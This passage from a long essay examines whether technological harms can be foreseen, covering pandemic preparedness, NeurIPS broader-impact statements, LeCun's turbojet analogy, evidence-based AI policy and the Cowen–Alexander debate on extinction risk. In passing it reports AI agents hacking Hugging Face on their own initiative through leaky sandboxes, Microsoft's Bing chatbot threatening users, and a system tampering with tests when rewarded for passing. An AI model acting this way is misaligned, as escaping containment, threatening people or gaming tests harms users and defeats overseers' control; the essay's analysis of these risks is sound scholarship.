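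In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had helped to build the index, compared estimates of each country's excess deaths with what one would expect from the ages of its people. Excess deaths are deaths above the normal number, including those that nobody recorded as COVID-19. After adjusting for income, they found that countries with higher scores on the index tended to have fewer excess deaths relative to this expectation. This pattern did not appear with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths.

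It is uncertain whether measured preparedness saved lives. The index records what a country has, which may differ from what it does in a crisis. The United States had excellent laboratories, but in February 2020 its national public health agency sent out faulty test kits, and widespread testing began weeks late. This failure is a reason to doubt scores based largely on published documents and to test equipment and staff in exercises, though it doesn't show that laboratories are useless.

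### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the UK Health Security Agency published a list of 24 families of viruses and bacteria to guide research on vaccines, tests and treatments. That autumn the British government ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise so far. Mengesha and colleagues report that in 2026 the government also assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities, and for the first time had a team try to find weaknesses in the assessment. This kind of review starts from what the country can do, so it depends less on a ranking of the most likely disasters.

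The Inquiry's second report, in November 2025, examined how ministers used the capacities they had. It cited modelling which suggested that imposing the March 2020 lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave, nearly half the total. Ministers could have saved those lives by acting faster on the evidence they had by then, without having predicted the virus years before.

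In 2025 the United States cut back several kinds of preparation. In July USAID, which had paid for PREDICT, handed its remaining work to the State Department. In August the US Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said these vaccines did not protect well enough against infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. In May his department had announced a programme of about the same size to develop vaccines from whole, inactivated viruses. It hopes each vaccine will protect against many strains of influenza or coronavirus. Such vaccines might work against a strain that nobody has seen. If they don't, manufacturers will have to grow the new virus before they can make a vaccine against it, whereas Moderna in 2020 needed only the virus's genetic sequence.

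## Computer scientists who say effects cannot be foreseen

Virologists can at least say that another pandemic will come. Computer scientists often say they know far less about the effects of their work, because they invent methods that other people may later use for almost anything. A faster way to train a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) may help a hospital read X-rays or help a police state pick out protesters in a crowd. The researcher who publishes the method does not control either use and may not have thought of them.

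Hardly anyone required these researchers to try to foresee such uses until a leading conference did in 2020. The results give some idea of how much they could have foreseen if they had tried. The claim that effects cannot be foreseen has since become important in arguments about whether governments should regulate AI.

### A statement with every paper

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest in AI, and a paper there can make a young researcher's career. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required every paper to carry a statement about its "potential broader impact", which meant any ethical questions it raised and how it might later affect society. The statement had to cover bad outcomes as well as good ones. The organisers could also reject a paper on ethical grounds, even if the science was good.

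Some researchers complained on social media. The organisers gave little guidance, and nobody could expect a reward for a good statement. Writing one was hardest for people whose work had no particular use yet, so the organisers let researchers with very theoretical or general papers write that a statement was "not applicable".

Researchers who develop general methods can sometimes foresee a good deal about how they will be used, as an exchange on Twitter that February showed. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist in Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that should be withheld because of its broader impact. Joseph Redmon, who had created a widely used program for recognising objects in images, replied that he had given up such research because of its military uses and the threat to privacy. He had raised both concerns in a 2018 paper about the program. He knew what kind of military use to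 expect, although he could not have said which army would use the program or when.

### What the authors wrote

For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that the conference accepted in 2020. They judged that 185 of these papers, about 10%, had in effect opted out. The share could have been anywhere from 7% to 11%, depending on how they classified the doubtful cases.

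| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

Three-quarters of the theorists wrote a statement even though the organisers had told them they did not have to. But half of all the statements had 138 words or fewer, and the shortest was "Not applicable".

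Authors also wrote more readily about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues found at least one synonym for "positive" in 90% of statements and at least one for "negative" in 80%. They admit that this measure is crude, since an author can promise to help hospitals without using any such word. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements more closely and found a similar pattern. Some authors left out harms, some denied that there were any, and others mentioned them only briefly.

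When authors did mention harms, they mostly raised ones the field was already discussing. In the sample of 300, 24% raised bias, 21% reliability and 19% privacy. Only 6% raised effects on work, which have since become one of the most common worries about AI.

This is poor evidence of what researchers could foresee, because few of them tried for long. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed authors about the new rule. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority of respondents had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16% had asked anyone outside their team for help. A few more hours or a conversation with a sociologist might have revealed harms that these researchers did not foresee.

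The longest statement, at 4,337 words, shows what more effort could achieve. It came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that was a forerunner of ChatGPT. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing the model's possible harms. They listed misuses including misinformation, phishing and fraudulent academic essays. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within weeks schools were struggling with essays that students had not written. New York City's schools blocked the program in January 2023 and lifted the ban four months later. OpenAI's researchers had forecast the problem in print two and a half years before ChatGPT's release, but few schools had prepared for it. Teachers had no reason to read a conference paper on language models, and the researchers were not obliged to warn them.

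### How the rule changed

In 2021, after authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility, the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist that included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could now put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page limit. They got one extra page but could fill it with other material, so any discussion of harm took up space they could have used for results.

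The checklist remained in use in 2026. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a paper on automated safety checks, reproduces a version that covers both positive and negative impacts. Authors may answer "No" or "N/A" if they explain why. *ACED-Bench* (2026) includes a further question about whether the research conforms to the conference's code of ethics.

The guidance also limits what authors have to foresee. Authors who improve the quality of generative models, which produce images or text, can reasonably point out that people might use them to make deepfakes for disinformation. But if a paper offers a general method for optimizing neural networks, its authors need not add that it would let people train deepfake models faster.

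This line makes sense because, if everyone who improved a general method had to mention deepfakes, thousands of papers would carry the same uninformative sentence. But the line also exempts the work with the widest effects. A general method that makes all training 20% cheaper probably helps the makers of deepfakes more than most papers about faces do, and many such improvements add up. Each researcher can truthfully say that their own improvement made little difference, so somebody else, such as a funder or a government, would have to consider the combined effect.

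### Why researchers seldom look

*That's important, but* (Do and Jiang, 2023) reports interviews with 20 researchers from various branches of computer science. The researchers generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so, mainly because they had no formal process or strategy for it and because academic life rewards fast progress and publications.

Both obstacles concern how researchers work rather than the limits of what anyone can know. Twenty interviews cannot show how common each obstacle is across the field. People who agree to discuss this subject are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so the typical researcher may do even less to anticipate consequences. Do and Jiang suggest involving the communities that a technology may affect and giving researchers more incentive to look for its effects.

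Software can supply part of the missing process. In 2024 Rock Yuren Pang and colleagues described BLIP, a program that gathers reports of technology's bad effects from online articles and sorts them by type. Using it, 15 computer scientists listed more harms, and more varied ones, than they did from memory or by searching the web. In 2025 Pooja Rao and colleagues presented RiskRAG, which drafts a report on an AI model's risks from the published descriptions of other models and from about 600 real incidents. Most of the 50 developers who tested it preferred its reports to the usual documentation. In a further study, RiskRAG encouraged developers, designers and media workers to choose models more carefully.

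These tools help people list possible harms, and may help them choose between products. It is less clear that they lead researchers to change a project, and a long list can hide an important harm among many unimportant ones. They also draw on harms that have already happened somewhere, so they cannot reveal a danger that nobody knows about. In 1930, a similar tool would have warned Midgley, who introduced CFCs, about poisonous refrigerants but not about damage to the ozone layer.

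### Turbojets in 1930

The best-known argument that it is too early to work on the safety of advanced AI comes from Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. TechSpot quotes him as saying that nobody had invented the turbojet by then and that engineers later made it extremely reliable. He added that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it".

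He explained the idea more fully in an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up, he said, but making a reliable one takes expertise, and airliners became very safe only after decades of careful engineering. He thought AI researchers had not begun the equivalent work because they had no good design for a superintelligent system. If he is right, safety depends mostly on knowing in detail how particular machines fail, which people can learn only from the machines.

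The early history of jet airliners supports him. The Comet was the first jet airliner in service, and in 1954 two of them broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it, as happens on every flight, until the metal cracked. The weakness was in the fuselage rather than the engines, so someone thinking about turbojets in 1930 probably would not have found it. Engineers who learned of it built later airliners differently.

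But people in 1930 could have given LeCun's imaginary questioner a useful answer. Britain had employed official air accident investigators since 1915. They only needed to know that new aircraft do fail and that somebody should find out why, not how jets would fail. This general measure, based on a rough forecast, worked on the Comet. However, TIME's editors added a note to the interview pointing out that the trial and error behind today's safe airliners killed thousands of passengers.

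Critics also object that LeCun chose a technology that turned out well. Someone who picks only technologies that became safe will always find that early worries were unnecessary. Other technologies of 1930 turned out badly. That October the R101, a British airship filled with hydrogen, crashed in France and killed 48 people, and airlines gave up hydrogen airships by the end of the decade. Midgley also demonstrated CFCs that year.

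This objection shows that the comparison is not evidence that AI will be safe. It doesn't refute the claim that engineers learn about safety from real designs, which would be just as true of a technology that failed. That claim has a different weakness, because engineers can learn from a disaster only if enough people survive it, as Bostrom argued about existential risks.

LeCun's advice not to build unsafe things also fits badly with the rest of his argument. Biologists are following that advice with mirror life, but only because some of them studied the danger before anyone had a working design. LeCun told TIME that he knew a way to make future AI safe, by building in objectives that it could not violate. If he can usefully discuss safeguards for a machine that nobody has designed, other people can usefully discuss how those safeguards might fail.

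### What LeCun says now

LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs. In September 2026 he told an audience in Paris that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He is working on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Four weeks later in Seoul he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). He expects AI to improve gradually, without a superhuman system suddenly appearing. He also said that today's AI mostly replays existing knowledge, though he made a large exception for mathematics and software.

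LeCun is forecasting which methods will fail and how fast the others will improve, not claiming that the future is unknowable. People can check these forecasts as the years pass. They give him a reason to be calm, which his comparison with 1930 did not.

LeCun's remarks about recent accidents move further from the turbojet argument. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on their own initiative. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said that the agents did what people had asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

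LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes. But if competent engineers would have prevented the incident, somebody could have foreseen it in enough detail to act. These systems exist and have already failed in public, so developers can no longer claim there is nothing to work on. His diagnosis amounts to an accusation of negligence, and it supports rules on containment at least as well as it supports his lack of concern.

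### Evidence before rules

Other computer scientists have applied the point about ignorance to politics. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them. The same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI models, and said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. Narayanan was also one of seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who argued that governments should hold the evidence for the risks to a high standard before adopting "highly committal" policies.

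Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence makes governments overlook certain risks. They argue that the available evidence is skewed, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies publish what suits them. In 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outsiders could not learn from the incident.

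They worry most about harms without precedent. They point to the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and say its earlier successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. They also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of AI rules now use similar words.

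These examples support a slightly different claim from the one Casper and colleagues are making. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights, and some of them argued against the launch the night before. In both cases the evidence existed and people played it down. The examples therefore give good reason to distrust an interested party who says there is no evidence, but they are little help in judging risks for which nobody has any. An argument can also be correct even if it resembles the tobacco industry's.

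Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, which produces the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registering the largest models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each.

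Casper and colleagues call the measures "risk-agnostic", meaning that nobody has to name a danger first. That is nearly true, but a rule that applies only to models above a certain cost still makes a rough forecast that expensive models are more dangerous. They also describe the risk of regulating the wrong companies as practically negligible, since those companies would only have more paperwork. But the record at NeurIPS shows that a paperwork rule can achieve little when nobody checks the answers. Casper and colleagues partly anticipate this, saying that documents change behaviour only when outsiders can examine them.

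In July 2025 Bommasani, his sixteen co-authors and three others defended evidence-based policy again in *Science*. This time they warned of the same abuse, citing tobacco and fossil fuels, and said that policymakers should not stay idle while they wait for evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, monitor AI's effects once it is in use, and protect outside researchers who look for faults. Most of these proposals would fit on the list of 15 measures.

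The two groups therefore agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want governments to gather evidence now, and both accept that weak evidence can count against heavy restrictions. They differ more over emphasis and trust. Bommasani's group gives weight to *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with, say, a search engine. This test is sensible for a familiar harm such as fraud, but hard to apply to a harm with no earlier version. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen authors in Bommasani's group did not disclose their ties to companies in the group's first article. The group's article in *Science* lists many such ties.

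Neither group says what should happen if a danger is severe and evidence of it would arrive only with the disaster. During the debate over SB 1047, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that ideally nobody will ever have evidence of an AI catastrophe. Governments can look for evidence of dangerous abilities instead, but they have to decide beforehand which abilities are dangerous.

### What a researcher can be expected to foresee

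The philosopher Heather Douglas offers a way to judge individual scientists in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). She argues that they have the same basic duty as everyone else to avoid recklessness and negligence, and that pursuing knowledge for its own sake doesn't exempt them. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and negligence means failing to notice one that a person should have noticed.

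Judging negligence requires deciding what a person should have noticed. Douglas judges scientists by what other competent scientists could foresee at the time. By this standard, Midgley was not negligent about the ozone layer, since no chemist in 1930 knew enough to suspect the danger. Redmon could not have pleaded ignorance about military uses, because he had written about them. That alone would not have made him reckless, since a risk has to be unreasonable as well as foreseen, and his program also had many good uses.

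This standard is a problem in a field where hardly anyone looks for harms. If 20 out of 20 colleagues would have missed a harm because none of them gave it an hour's thought, each can say that he did no worse than his peers. An American court considered a similar excuse in 1932, after two coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs towing them had missed the storm warnings because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court still held the tug owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade can lag behind what is prudent. The owners could not have predicted that gale months earlier, but they knew that gales happen and that a radio was cheap.

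The same reasoning suggests that computer scientists have a modest duty to spend some hours on the question, ask someone who knows the field where people will use the method, and check records of what similar methods have done. Researchers who have done that and found nothing can fairly say they did not foresee the harm. A team about to release a product to a hundred million people should do far more than a student with a theorem, because the team can foresee much more of what will follow and has more power to change it.

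Douglas adds that scientists can hand the duty to consider consequences to somebody else, such as an ethics board, but only by giving up some of their freedom to decide what to study. If computer scientists want to leave the consequences to society but also oppose outside oversight, nobody would have that duty.

### Sincere claims and convenient ones

A researcher who says that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology may be sincere or may be avoiding an unwelcome subject. The claim may be true or false in either case. Rutherford was sincere but wrong about atomic energy, and a company's lawyer who makes the claim to avoid the subject might still be right.

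One way to test the claim that effects cannot be foreseen is to compare what scientists say about harms with what they say about benefits. A scientist who tells a funder that a method will speed up drug discovery within ten years is forecasting its uses. If the same scientist tells an ethics reviewer that its uses are too remote to discuss, at least one of the statements is careless. The difference is not necessarily dishonest, since funders ask for benefits, but it weakens the claim.

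Private records, when they exist, are better evidence. An email about a danger can prove that a company foresaw it. But Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting safety concerns in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. The absence of such records therefore proves very little, which is one reason to require written risk assessments.

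Asking what would change a person's mind also helps. Transformer argues that anyone sincerely committed to evidence-based rules should name specific findings that would justify acting, and that people who refuse may want no rules. That is a fair test for someone who has had time to think, though some honest sceptics may not know which findings would matter. People who truly regret their ignorance should also welcome easy ways to reduce it, such as reports of accidents.

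A financial interest is a reason to examine someone's claims more closely, but it doesn't prove that they are insincere. LeCun told TIME that working at Meta coloured his opinions to some extent. Yet he dismissed large language models while Meta was investing in them, and he has kept much the same views about AI risk since he left. He now runs an AI company, so he still has a financial interest, but his consistency suggests that he means what he says.

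The 1,898 statements from 2020 could help to show whether a harm was unforeseeable, because their authors wrote them before the harm could look obvious in hindsight. For each harm that AI has done since then, someone could count how many authors in each branch of the field had mentioned it. If dozens of authors who worked on similar methods had named it, the rest could hardly call it unforeseeable. If none had, that would be weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen it, because nearly half of the authors surveyed had spent less than an hour looking.

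## Cowen and Alexander on whether uncertainty favours going ahead

Computer scientists who say that nobody can foresee AI's effects usually conclude that it is too early for rules. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen went further, arguing on his blog that nobody can foresee what AI will do and that society should go ahead with it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied within days that Cowen had committed a fallacy. Alexander had found a real mistake, but he did not answer Cowen's better argument.

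### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen starts by saying that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history". They have been fairly safe from attack, and no technology has radically changed how they live. He expects AI to bring such a change, and he thinks their safety is under strain.

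He then argues that nobody is good at predicting the medium- or long-term effects of a radical new technology. When printing began, no one had any real idea what it would bring. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but Cowen also connects it with the wars of religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. People at the start of the fossil fuel era knew just as little. He concludes that the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including human extinction, as pretty unlikely. He also warns that people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because it is easier to describe how a society might be destroyed than how a changed one would hold together.

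In his other argument, Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option. He thinks the long period of stability is ending anyway, and that a society that refuses AI may get the upheaval without the benefits, which include cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer American lead over China. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

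Cowen supports research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He disagrees much more with people who would halt or slow AI than with people who prepare for it.

### An alien starship

Alexander's reply on Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, gives the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" to the argument that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Few people would defend the argument in that form, so Alexander looks for a better version. He tests three on an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what the starship was going to do, but hardly anyone would find that reassuring.

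One version of the argument relies on base rates, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none of them killed everyone, so the risk from the next one looks like roughly zero. Alexander answers that more intelligent species have replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times in human evolution, and the older species disappeared each time, so the risk looks like roughly 100%. He doesn't endorse either figure, but wants Cowen to give a reason for preferring one comparison to the other.

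Both comparisons are weak. If each of the hundred inventions had carried a 1% risk of killing everyone, people would have had a 37% chance of surviving them all. Some early human species probably evolved into later ones instead of being wiped out by them.

Another version counts scenarios. Alexander lists six harmless things the aliens might be doing, such as studying humans, looking for converts or heading for Venus, and one deadly one. If every scenario on a list is equally likely, the danger depends on who writes the list:

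| How someone divides the possibilities | Harmless scenarios | Deadly scenarios | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's short list | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| More kinds of harmless visit | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| Still more kinds of harmless visit | 199 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Short list, with ten ways for the aliens to kill everyone | 6 | 10 | 63% |

Nobody has learned anything about the aliens between one row and the next, so dividing an outcome into finer cases should divide its probability too. If the aliens have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and could do it in ten equally likely ways, each way has a 1% chance and the total is still 10%. Cowen may be right that every specific scenario is unlikely, but that doesn't make extinction unlikely.

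A narrower version of Cowen's complaint about nine-part arguments for doom holds. If each of nine steps has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all nine are true is only 13%. That is a good reason to distrust any one detailed story about how AI kills everyone. But to estimate the total risk, people also have to consider the other ways that could happen.

The last version of the argument that Alexander considers is that a danger nobody can prove has a probability of zero. He recalls doctors who said early in the COVID-19 pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, before anyone had studied the question. A lack of evidence is reassuring only if somebody has looked where evidence would probably have turned up.

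### The 50% rule

Alexander ends with his own rule, which is that people who are totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is "bloxors are greeblic", which contains two invented words. He argues that anyone who prefers a different number must be relying on some information and should say what it is.

This rule has the same weakness as counting scenarios. Suppose someone who knows nothing about AI considers the statements that AI will kill everyone, that AI will make everyone rich, and that AI will change very little. Each gets 50%, for a total of 150%, although at most one can be true. Greaves's bookshelf example raises the same difficulty.

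*Culture War Roundup for the week of January 15, 2024* (2024), a thread on the discussion forum The Motte, raises a subtler problem. One participant noted that if each of 100 bloxors independently has a 50% chance of being greeblic, the chance that 70 or more of them are is only about 1 in 25,000. Someone who claims to know nothing about bloxors would then be almost certain that fewer than 70 are greeblic. Another participant replied that the bloxors need not be independent. If every total from 0 to 100 is equally likely, each bloxor still has a 50% chance, but the chance of 70 or more rises to about 31%. Both sets of beliefs are consistent with Alexander's rule, so a person who knows nothing about bloxors has no basis for choosing between them.

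One participant reports that Alexander limits the rule to elementary statements and excludes combinations such as "bloxors are greeblic and bloxors are grue". But someone who doesn't understand a statement can't tell whether it is elementary. For example, extinction might require people to build extremely powerful AI, lose control of it and fail to stop it from killing everyone. At 50% for each step, the risk of extinction is 12.5%. Someone else could say that people will survive only if researchers find a way to control such systems, every developer uses it and it keeps working. At 50% for each of those, the risk is 87.5%.

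Alexander keeps the 50% rule in a later Astral Codex Ten essay, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, but makes little use of it. He says that people object to 50% for AI because they know a good deal, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. He put the risk of extinction at 33% in his reply to Cowen, and at 20% before 2100 in the later essay. He reached these numbers by weighing arguments, so the failure of the 50% rule doesn't refute them.

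A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it, which matters for preparedness. Alexander notes that 50% can describe a coin known to be fair or one that nobody has examined, and says that people who care about the difference can ask. A participant at The Motte thought the difference deserved more attention. Suppose an observer puts the chance of heads at 66%, and the next flip comes up tails. Her estimate might fall to 50% if she had seen only one flip before, but only to about 65% if she had seen a hundred.

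Her reasons for saying 66% don't matter for a single bet on the next flip, but they matter a great deal to someone who can watch a few more flips before betting, because a poorly supported estimate is likely to change. A government that can have a technology released in stages is in that position. If two technologies carry the same estimated risk, waiting is worth more for the one that people will soon understand much better.

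### Refusing AI is also a leap

Alexander mentions Cowen's call to take the plunge only to joke that modern America, which excels at strangling innovation, has finally met a problem that only obstructionists can solve. He doesn't answer Cowen's point that standing still is impossible. That point can hold even if extinction is fairly likely, because people deciding whether to develop a technology still have to compare the danger of developing it with the danger of refusing it.

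Suppose that going ahead with AI carries a 10% risk of global catastrophe. Refusing it might still leave a 9% risk, because people would face wars and pandemics without its help or because a less careful country would build it instead. Going ahead would then add only one percentage point, compared with eight if refusing left a 2% risk. The starship example shows that people aren't safe just because they don't understand a danger. It doesn't show what to do about a danger that people would create themselves and might benefit from, because nobody on Earth chose to bring the starship here.

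Cowen can fairly ask his critics to estimate both risks, but he needs the estimates too. He can't say that refusal is the worse gamble while holding that nobody can foresee the results of either choice. He applies his agnosticism mostly to other people's fears and makes confident forecasts himself. He expects the good effects of AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and he rules out an international agreement to restrain it. He may be right on both points, but they are still forecasts about a radical technology.

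A society that has to develop AI eventually can still choose how to do it and allow time for safety work. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* agrees that society is already taking the plunge, and concludes that people should concentrate on "the smart things we can do". Cowen's grants for alignment research are an example. If he is right that upheaval will come whatever anyone decides about AI, that is a strong reason to build up reserves, monitoring and competent institutions, which would help with many kinds of upheaval, but a much weaker reason to develop AI as fast as possible.

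In the same reply, Alexander disputes Cowen's agnosticism, pointing out that Cowen had also thought recent progress in AI unpredictable, and that the people who did predict it are now worried about controlling AI. Their record is a good reason to listen to them about how capable AI will become, but it is weaker evidence about whether capable AI will be dangerous. People who build a technology may also tend to overrate its power.

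### What Popper's argument rules out

Cowen tells readers that at some point their "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to pull them away from worrying about extinction. The philosopher Karl Popper gave perhaps the best-known argument that nobody can predict history. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s "Historicism"*, sets it out in five steps, of which the first three matter here:

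1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper went on to reject theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found laws of historical development. He thought the second step almost obvious, because anyone who could fully describe tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would soon run out of food. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about farming and birth control.

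For AI, the argument means that nobody can now describe the methods researchers will discover in ten years' time, including methods for controlling AI. This supports optimists no more than pessimists. Unforeseen discoveries saved people from the famine that Malthus expected, but an unforeseen discovery about uranium made the atomic bomb possible. Someone who expects researchers to discover in time how to make AI safe is predicting future knowledge, which Popper said nobody could do.

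Popper himself limited the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies that Y will happen. Science mostly produces the conditional kind. Astronomers can prophesy an eclipse because they can combine such predictions with facts about the solar system, which is isolated and repeats its movements. Human society has neither feature, so Popper concluded that our ability to prophesy eclipses is no reason to expect that we can prophesy revolutions.

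"AI will kill everyone by 2050" and "AI will turn out well" are both prophecies in this sense. An example of a conditional claim is that a system will often tamper with a test if developers reward it for passing and tampering would let it pass. Researchers can check this by building such a system. Szilard's idea of a chain reaction was also conditional, and he worked it out years before anyone knew which element could sustain one.

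Conditional claims are less reliable when they concern a system that nobody has built, because its designers may use methods unknown today and results from today's systems may not apply to it. Popper's argument is a reason to keep testing such claims as the technology changes, but not a reason to dismiss them.

He also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, cite one forecast that overestimated technological change and one that underestimated it. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal extraction to predict that the rate of technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use and expected it to settle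 at around 72%. It is now about 92% in the United States. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on people's views of history than on technical knowledge. The "strong skeptics" they describe think long-term technological forecasts are meaningless or not worth much attention. This position is close to Cowen's agnosticism, though Cowen is confident that AI will be transformative.

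Popper's own advice for an unpredictable world was "piecemeal social engineering", which means pursuing one specific goal at a time, watching for unwanted effects and correcting mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he rejected large-scale planning because planners can't allow for knowledge that nobody yet has. A Popperian would therefore distrust a grand plan to control the whole future of AI, but would also be unlikely to recommend plunging ahead, because that is hard to do in small steps.

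### Whether anyone can estimate the risk of extinction

Alexander wanted Cowen to give a number. Cowen wanted more rigour from people who fear extinction and, according to *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, challenged them in an interview on the podcast EconTalk to produce a mathematical model of the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a more careful case against these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They object to governments acting on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. They don't object to forecasting in general, or to giving probabilities for unique events. They consider three ways to justify an estimate of extinction risk.

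A forecaster can estimate a risk from similar past cases, as a car insurer does with drivers in the same city. Narayanan and Kapoor say that human extinction from AI has no such reference class, since neither the extinction of animals nor the Industrial Revolution helps much in predicting whether people will build superintelligent AI and lose control of it.

A forecaster can also rely on a tested theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Nothing comparable exists for AI, where the outcome depends on inventions and how governments respond.

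Writing down a model doesn't remove the guesswork. In a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, a reader multiplied five probabilities: 95% that people achieve human-level AI, 65% that they build powerful agents before alignment becomes easy, 20% that alignment then fails, 50% that such an AI could take over, and 15% that no well-behaved AI prevents it. The result is about 0.9%, but it rises to nearly 8% if the 20% and the 15% both become 50%. Still, writing the model down lets people see which two guesses they should argue about, which they couldn't tell from the final number alone.

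Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% risk of extinction from AI by 2100, and a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. That so few did is mild evidence against Cowen's warning that long argument makes people more pessimistic, although many participants had probably heard the arguments before.

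### Checking the forecasters

The remaining way to justify an estimate is the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use track records to tell who exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Forecasts are commonly graded with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each forecast and what happened. Using this score, we would need about a trillion forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling the two forecasters apart.

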